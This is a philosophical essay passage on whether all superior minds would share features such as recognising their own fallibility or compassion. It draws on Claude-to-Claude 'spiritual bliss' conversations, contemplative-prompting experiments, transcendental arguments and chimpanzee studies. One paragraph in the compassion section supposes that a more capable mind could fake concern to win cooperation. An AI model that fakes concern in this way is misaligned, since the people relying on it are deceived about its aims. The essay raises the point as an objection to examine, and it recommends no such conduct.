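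In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, the essayist Scott Alexander offers an explanation for spiritual talk between Claude models that doesn't require any insight on their part. When people ask an AI to copy a picture and then repeatedly copy the result, they often end up with a grotesque caricature, because a slight bias in each copy adds to the last. Claude may likewise have a slight leaning toward spiritual talk that grows as two Claudes reply to each other. If the odds of a spiritual reply start at 1 to 1,000 and each turn multiplies them by 1.15, they are slightly better than even after 50 turns.

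Another possibility is that conversations between two polite assistants simply end up this way when they have nothing to do. Each agrees with the other and thanks it, and their own nature is an obvious topic for two AIs. The much lower rate in conversations with a task fits this explanation fairly well, and the explanation is compatible with Alexander's.

Or perhaps the models like the state and steer toward it. They describe it as joyful, but that doesn't show they were trying to reach it, since a model can describe many things as joyful. People are also quick to see an inner life in such text. In 2022, for example, the Google researcher Blake Lemoine came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient (Stuff, *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss*, 2025).

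None of these explanations gives us much reason to think that minds in general converge on enlightenment. Two copies of one model have the same training, so it isn't surprising that they agree, and their Sanskrit comes from human books. Enlightenment is also supposed to last, but a copy of Claude that has declared cosmic unity with another starts its next conversation with no memory of it, and nobody has shown that it deceives itself any less before then. We don't know whether either copy experienced anything.

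Other researchers have deliberately tried to put contemplative ideas into models. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes four principles: mindfulness, for continuous self-correction; emptiness, for holding any single goal less rigidly; non-duality, for treating self and others as less separate; and boundless care for all beings. In its experiments, models prompted with these principles gave safer answers on a test and cooperated far more in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

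The effect on cooperation was more than seven standard deviations, but that figure is large partly because one model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to behave in much the same way, which makes the standard deviation small. The prompt also comes close to telling the model to cooperate. A model needs little wisdom to reach that conclusion from a prompt stating that the line between itself and its opponent is an illusion and that it should care for all beings.

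The experiments show that we can influence these models with reasons drawn from human traditions. This is a form of practical address, but it is unsurprising because the models learned from those traditions. The experiments don't show that a model would find the principles for itself. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* treats these principles as something engineers must build in, and Johnson and colleagues treat the skills of wise machines the same way. Vervaeke wanted machines to care about truth and goodness on their own account, and a model that stops cooperating when someone deletes the prompt doesn't care in that way.

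## The philosophical work that would test the claim

Most claims about what all minds share are still too vague for any discovery to count against them. Making them precise takes argument more than evidence, so philosophers needn't wait for more minds that learned without human help.

Suppose someone proposes that a certain feature is universal among superior minds and makes them commensurable with ours. They would have six tasks.

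| Task | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the class of minds and the sense of commensurability | We can tell whether something is in the class without first checking for the feature | The definition of the class already includes the feature |
| 2. Derive the feature from what defines the class, without assuming human psychology | Every premise is true of all members, whatever their history | Someone describes a member that manages without the feature |
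| 3. Show that greater capacity doesn't remove the need for it | The need remains however much speed and memory we add | Beyond some capacity, a mind does as well or better without it |
| 4. Show that it is thick enough to use | We can name a prediction, criticism or appeal that works because both minds have it | Both minds have it and can do nothing with it |
| 5. Find cases independent of human influence | Minds have it that got it neither from our ancestors nor from us | All the known cases are our relatives or our pupils |
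| 6. Say what would refute it | We can describe the discovery in advance | Defenders could dismiss any counterexample as not really a mind |

Succeeding at all six tasks is hard because what helps with one often hurts another. "Every finite mind eventually runs out of time" is easy to derive and remains true however much a mind's capacity increases, but it gives us nothing to say to such a mind. Richer features, such as a sense of justice, would be very useful if we had them in common, but they are much harder to derive.

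Narens, who doubted that aliens would need the general idea of a whole number, also gives a good example of how to do the second task. A grey patch on a white wall looks the same grey in dim and bright light. If the wall reflects 80% of the light and the patch 20%, the patch sends back a quarter as much light as the wall, whether the lamp is weak or strong. A creature that needs to recognise things as the light changes would therefore do well to track that ratio. The premises are a fact about light and a need that many creatures have, and neither mentions human beings. (The result is thin, however. Two minds that agreed about the grey patch would have a thing they could both point to, and little else.)

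### Stroud's objection

Many attempts at the second task are transcendental arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* gives their usual form: Y is possible only if X is true, Y plainly happens, so X is true. Immanuel Kant made them famous, and P. F. Strawson revived them. Strawson argued that I can't think of my experiences as mine unless I can distinguish how things are from how I experience them. He thought I could make this distinction only if I experienced objects that don't depend on me, so there must be such objects.

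In a 1968 article, Barry Stroud replied that a sceptic can accept the reasoning and weaken the conclusion. Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, divides the objection into three steps. Wherever the argument concludes that something must be true, the sceptic says it is enough that we believe it. Strawson would then have shown only that we must believe in independent objects. To show that this belief is true, we need what Stroud later called a "bridge of necessity". The available bridges are idealism, which denies any gap between thought and reality, and verificationism. But anyone who accepts either can answer the sceptic without the original argument.

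An obvious target is Davidson's argument that we can't interpret a mind without taking most of its beliefs to be true. He may be right, but this could be a limit on how we can think about minds rather than on what minds can be like. If so, any mind we interpreted would seem to have mostly true beliefs, whether or not it did.

The hopeful argument is in a better position than Strawson's, though, because most of the proposed universals are ways of thinking. If we want to reason with a mind that considers itself fallible, the mind only needs to hold that belief, whether or not it is true. Stroud allowed that thinking in one way may require thinking in another. This weaker conclusion would be enough here if it covered every thinker.

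Stephan Körner raised a separate worry at about the same time as Stroud, that an argument might show only that creatures like us couldn't think without a certain belief, and not that nobody could. Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments*, quotes C. D. Broad's doubt that Kant had proved more than that "all human beings must believe" such things as the law of causation. For superior minds, this worry seems to deserve more attention than Stroud's original point, because an argument that covers only human thinkers can't establish anything about them.

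Stern also makes one of the main replies to Stroud. He asks why it should be easier to know that one thought requires another than to know that a thought requires something in the world. In both cases we rely on intuitions about what is possible, not on introspection, which is how we know we are in pain. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help the hopeful argument, since it means that claims about what every thinker must believe are no easier to prove than claims about the world. Stern still recommends modesty. A sceptic who distrusts the senses because they sometimes err has the same reason to distrust our intuitions about necessity. Those intuitions look especially unreliable about alien minds, because we may find a mind inconceivable only through lack of imagination.

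Schüz gives a more ambitious reply to Stroud's objection, which has to work against every argument of this kind, including those nobody has thought of yet. Schüz argues that the objection's defenders therefore need a general account of objectivity, which they can get only from a transcendental argument of their own. He concludes that some beliefs are true because they make up our standard of objectivity, like the metre bar in Paris, which once fixed what counted as a metre. But other people measured in feet, which they could convert into metres because both are units of length. We would still need to show that a superior mind's standard of objectivity could be converted into ours.

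Other philosophers claim less for transcendental arguments. Strawson later said that sceptical doubts are idle because they can't shift beliefs so deeply embedded in our thinking. That may be a good answer to someone who doubts the external world, but different beliefs might be embedded in a different mind. Another option is to give up the claim of necessity and treat a transcendental argument as an inference to the best explanation. This suits convergent universals well, since we could argue that a common problem explains a shared feature better than common ancestry or copying does.

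A successful derivation of a necessary universal would have to rely on facts about the minds themselves, not on what we need to understand them. The earlier proof about finite-state machines and brackets is a good model because it uses only the number of states, and so covers machines that nobody has imagined. Stroud's sceptic can't reply that we merely have to believe its conclusion.

Where no such proof is available, observation can refute a claim of necessity. Some philosophers argued that nobody could guide their actions by sight without being aware of their body's position. Ian Waterman lost almost all sensation below the neck, and at first he could barely move without falling. With training, he learned to walk again by watching his movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents his case as a counterexample, although philosophers dispute whether a claim that one patient can refute was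 the right kind of claim to make.

### Chimpanzees, children and octopuses

Comparisons with animals and children can help us judge how much a shared feature contributes to mutual understanding, because we already know roughly how well they and human adults understand each other.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, hid a grape under one of two cups and let a chimpanzee choose a cup. They then replaced the other cup with half a grape and let the animal choose again. Nine chimpanzees took the half grape in about 11% of trials when they had watched the hiding, and in about 53% when a screen had blocked their view. This was quite reasonable, since a guaranteed half grape is worth as much on average as an even chance of a whole one.

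The animals might only have been reacting to the screen, so Jones and Call used it in every trial of a second experiment and varied the number of cups. Ten chimpanzees took the half grape in about 11% of trials with one cup and 37% with two. In another experiment, the researchers revealed what was under the cup the animal hadn't chosen. If it was empty, the chimpanzees took the half grape only 13% of the time, but if the grape had been there, they took it 71% of the time. (An earlier version of this test had given no clear overall difference.)

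Chimpanzees also weigh evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave them conflicting clues about where a reward was. The animals changed their minds when the new evidence was stronger than the old and kept their first belief when the new evidence was weaker. A direct view of the food was one of the strong clues, according to 404 Media's *Chimps are capable of human like rational thought breakthrough study finds*.

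It is less clear whether the animals know they are uncertain. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes. But they also explain the objection that an animal might feel anxious and take the safe option without thinking about its own beliefs.

Subias and colleagues describe another experiment that bears directly on commensurability. Chimpanzees and children chose the box that seemed to hold the larger reward, then saw both boxes from another side, through lenses that changed the rewards' apparent size. The chimpanzees and the five-year-olds looked again from above before deciding, but the three-year-olds didn't. In a second test, a partner pointed to the other box. Children of all ages tended to look again, while the chimpanzees took no notice of the disagreement.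 This finding may not be final, since an abstract from ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, describes new studies of how chimpanzees respond to social sources of information.

A mind can also correct a mistake without learning whom to distrust. In *Nonverbal Rationality* (2025), Blakey and colleagues showed two-year-olds, dogs and pigs one person who always indicated where a reward was and another who was right only half the time. According to the summary in *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* (2025), neither the children nor the animals distinguished between the two when both used a new signal.

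A keeper can change a chimpanzee's mind about where a grape is by lifting a cup, because they can both see the cup and both understand the value of a grape. She can't explain to the chimpanzee why she is running the experiment. Their shared ability to revise beliefs lets them deal with each other about things they can both see and care about, but little else.

Octopuses are better evidence of convergence because they are more distant relatives. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably something like a small worm. Yet octopuses have eyes with lenses, as we do, and in 2009 Julian Finn and his colleagues reported that some in Indonesia carry halves of coconut shells to shelter in later. A diver who sees this can understand what the shell is for, since people need shelter too. But she learns this by watching, and the octopus learns nothing about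 why she is there.

The inference from these cases to superior minds is uncertain because humans are the more capable party in all of them. A feature could appear in octopuses, chimpanzees and people, and still disappear in minds beyond ours, much as one of Stockfish's measures became easier and then harder to find in AlphaZero's network. There may also be no single scale to extend upwards. Jones and Call note that children can reason "it isn't here, so it's there" at about two and a half, but can't reason "it's here, so it isn't there" until about five. In one earlier study, chimpanzees resembled older children on the second inference and younger ones on the first. If even such close relatives differ in this way, we can't predict what superior minds would be like from our own.

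### Recognising that one might be wrong

Recognition of one's own fallibility is the best candidate so far, and both Vervaeke's argument from finitude and Davidson's argument about belief support it. The first task can use the class of finite minds that act in an open-ended world, and commensurability in the sense of assessment. We can tell whether something belongs to this class without asking what it thinks of itself.

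Half of the second task is easy, because the argument from finitude already gives us good reason to think that such minds are fallible. We still need to show that they recognise their fallibility. This is the reverse of Stroud's problem, which was how to get from a belief to its truth.

One way to close this gap is to show that a mind benefits from recognising its own fallibility. Suppose half of a mind's guesses are about clear cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and half are about murky ones, where it is right 50% of the time. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. Checking always gives the right answer but deducts 2 points. A mind that never checks averages 7.25 points, one that always checks gets 8, and one that checks only the murky cases averages 8.75. The mind therefore does best when it knows which of its guesses to doubt. But this makes the feature convergent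 at most, because a mind that always checks does fairly well without knowing which guesses are doubtful.

Greater capacity makes the problem worse. If checking subtracts only 0.2 points, always checking scores 9.8 and checking only the murky cases scores 9.65. The more capable mind should check everything and no longer needs to keep track of its doubts, so the argument fails at the third task.

To repair it, we need problems for which checking never becomes easy. Weather is a plausible example. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a million times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A simpler example is a device that reads a mind's prediction of what the device will do and then does the opposite. No amount of memory would let the mind give the device a correct prediction. A mind that deals with such problems has to decide how far to trust itself.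 We would still have to show that superior minds have reason to deal with them, but this seems likely for any mind that makes long-term plans in a world with other minds.

For the fourth task, a superior mind that recognises its own fallibility might still not listen to us. Suppose it is right 99.9% of the time about yes-or-no questions of some kind, we are right 90% of the time, and our mistakes are unrelated to its own. If we disagree with it, the chance that it is wrong rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%. It could still reasonably ignore us unless checking took little effort or the stakes were high. If we instead point to a gap in a specific line of its proof, it can look for itself, and our record doesn't matter. Recognising fallibility is therefore thick enough for criticism only when we can also show the other mind something it can check. That requires a shared notation or shared objects,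 and the claim that we would have either needs a separate argument.

The evidence for the fifth task is weak. Chimpanzees may have inherited their caution from an ancestor they share with us, and language models learned to say "I might be wrong" from people. Octopuses would be a good test, and so would artificial systems that had learned to cope with a varied world without training on human text.

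The sixth task is easier. We could give a mind the chimpanzees' choice between a small certain reward and the result of its own guess. If its choices never depended on how good its evidence was, and it still did better than we do on problems where checking took a lot of effort, that would refute the claim that this recognition is necessary. We would need to find many such minds before giving up the claim that the recognition is convergent.

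### Compassion

Compassion, meaning being moved by another's suffering to relieve it, runs into a problem much earlier, because a finite mind might live alone or might never have met anything that could suffer. We could restrict the class to minds that evolved in social groups, but that would exclude most artificial minds. Compassion could also fail every task without refuting the modest claim, because it belongs to the stronger claim about shared values.

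The argument fails mainly at the derivation. Karl-Otto Apel argued that a commitment to truth already requires an ethical attitude to others. Jürgen Habermas disagreed and thought the ethical commitment comes from speech that aims at mutual understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces both versions to C. S. Peirce's link between truth and consensus. In both, the attitudes are ones like respect and tolerance for other people's views, which one can have without compassion. A mind could consider our objections to its proof fairly and not care that we were in pain. It also owes this respect only to those it inquires or talks with, which leaves out infants and most animals.

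Korsgaard's argument that we must value humanity has a similar limit. In a simple version, I can treat my needs as reasons only if I value myself. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Satan could use this version to conclude that his devilish nature is valuable. A more careful version avoids this by concluding only that a rational agent must value itself as a rational agent. But even if that agent must also value other rational agents, this wouldn't establish compassion for everything that suffers, since many things that suffer aren't rational agents.

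One might instead derive compassion from the benefits of cooperation. This argument faces a close parallel to Stroud's first step, because others need only believe that a mind cares about them to cooperate with it. A mind that could fake concern well would get the same benefits, and a more capable mind would presumably be better at faking and might need fewer partners. So this derivation would fail the third task even if it passed the second.

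Compassion does very well at the fourth task, because we could appeal to a compassionate mind by showing it that something hurt us, and could predict much of what it would do next. The evidence from animals on the fifth task is mixed. In 2005 Joan Silk and her colleagues let chimpanzees choose between food for themselves alone and the same food for themselves plus some for a neighbour. The chimpanzees chose the generous option no more often when a neighbour was present than when there was none. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that young chimpanzees would hand a person an object she was reaching for. Octopuses mostly live alone and sometimes eat one another, and a mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch. If a lineage like that became very intelligent, we'd have little reason to expect it to be compassionate.

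The sixth task is simple, and its result counts against the claim. The intelligent sociopaths whom Pearce discussed show that intelligence doesn't require compassion even in humans. A defender could still argue that minds tend to converge on compassion if they have raised helpless young or if people brought them up with care. To extend this to other minds, they would need an argument that understanding suffering motivates any mind to relieve it. Attempts so far have either assumed this or built it into the meaning of "understanding" or "wisdom".

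### Which tasks argument can finish

Philosophers could finish the first and sixth tasks by argument alone, since these consist of stating clearly what the claim is and what would count against it. Argument can also show that a derivation fails, as it does with the step from respect to compassion, but it usually can't show that one succeeds for minds nobody has imagined. We need formal results like the one about brackets to show that, and the third task needs them even more because it concerns capacities we can't yet observe. The fourth needs both a theory of what two parties could communicate and some experience of trying, while the fifth can be completed only by observation.

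Graham searches generously for truths that aliens might share, and treats finding out exactly which ones any intelligence must have as a separate task. That seems right as long as the truths are tested strictly.

Researchers could start by training small artificial agents from scratch in a simulated world, with no human text and no direct reward for expressing doubt, and giving some of them a hundred times as much memory and computing time as others. They could then offer each agent the chimpanzees' choice and see whether it became more willing to take the small certain reward when its evidence was poor. If the larger agents lost this tendency on easy problems but kept it on problems like the weather, that would support the repaired argument about fallibility. If they lost it on both and still did better, the argument would fail at the third task.
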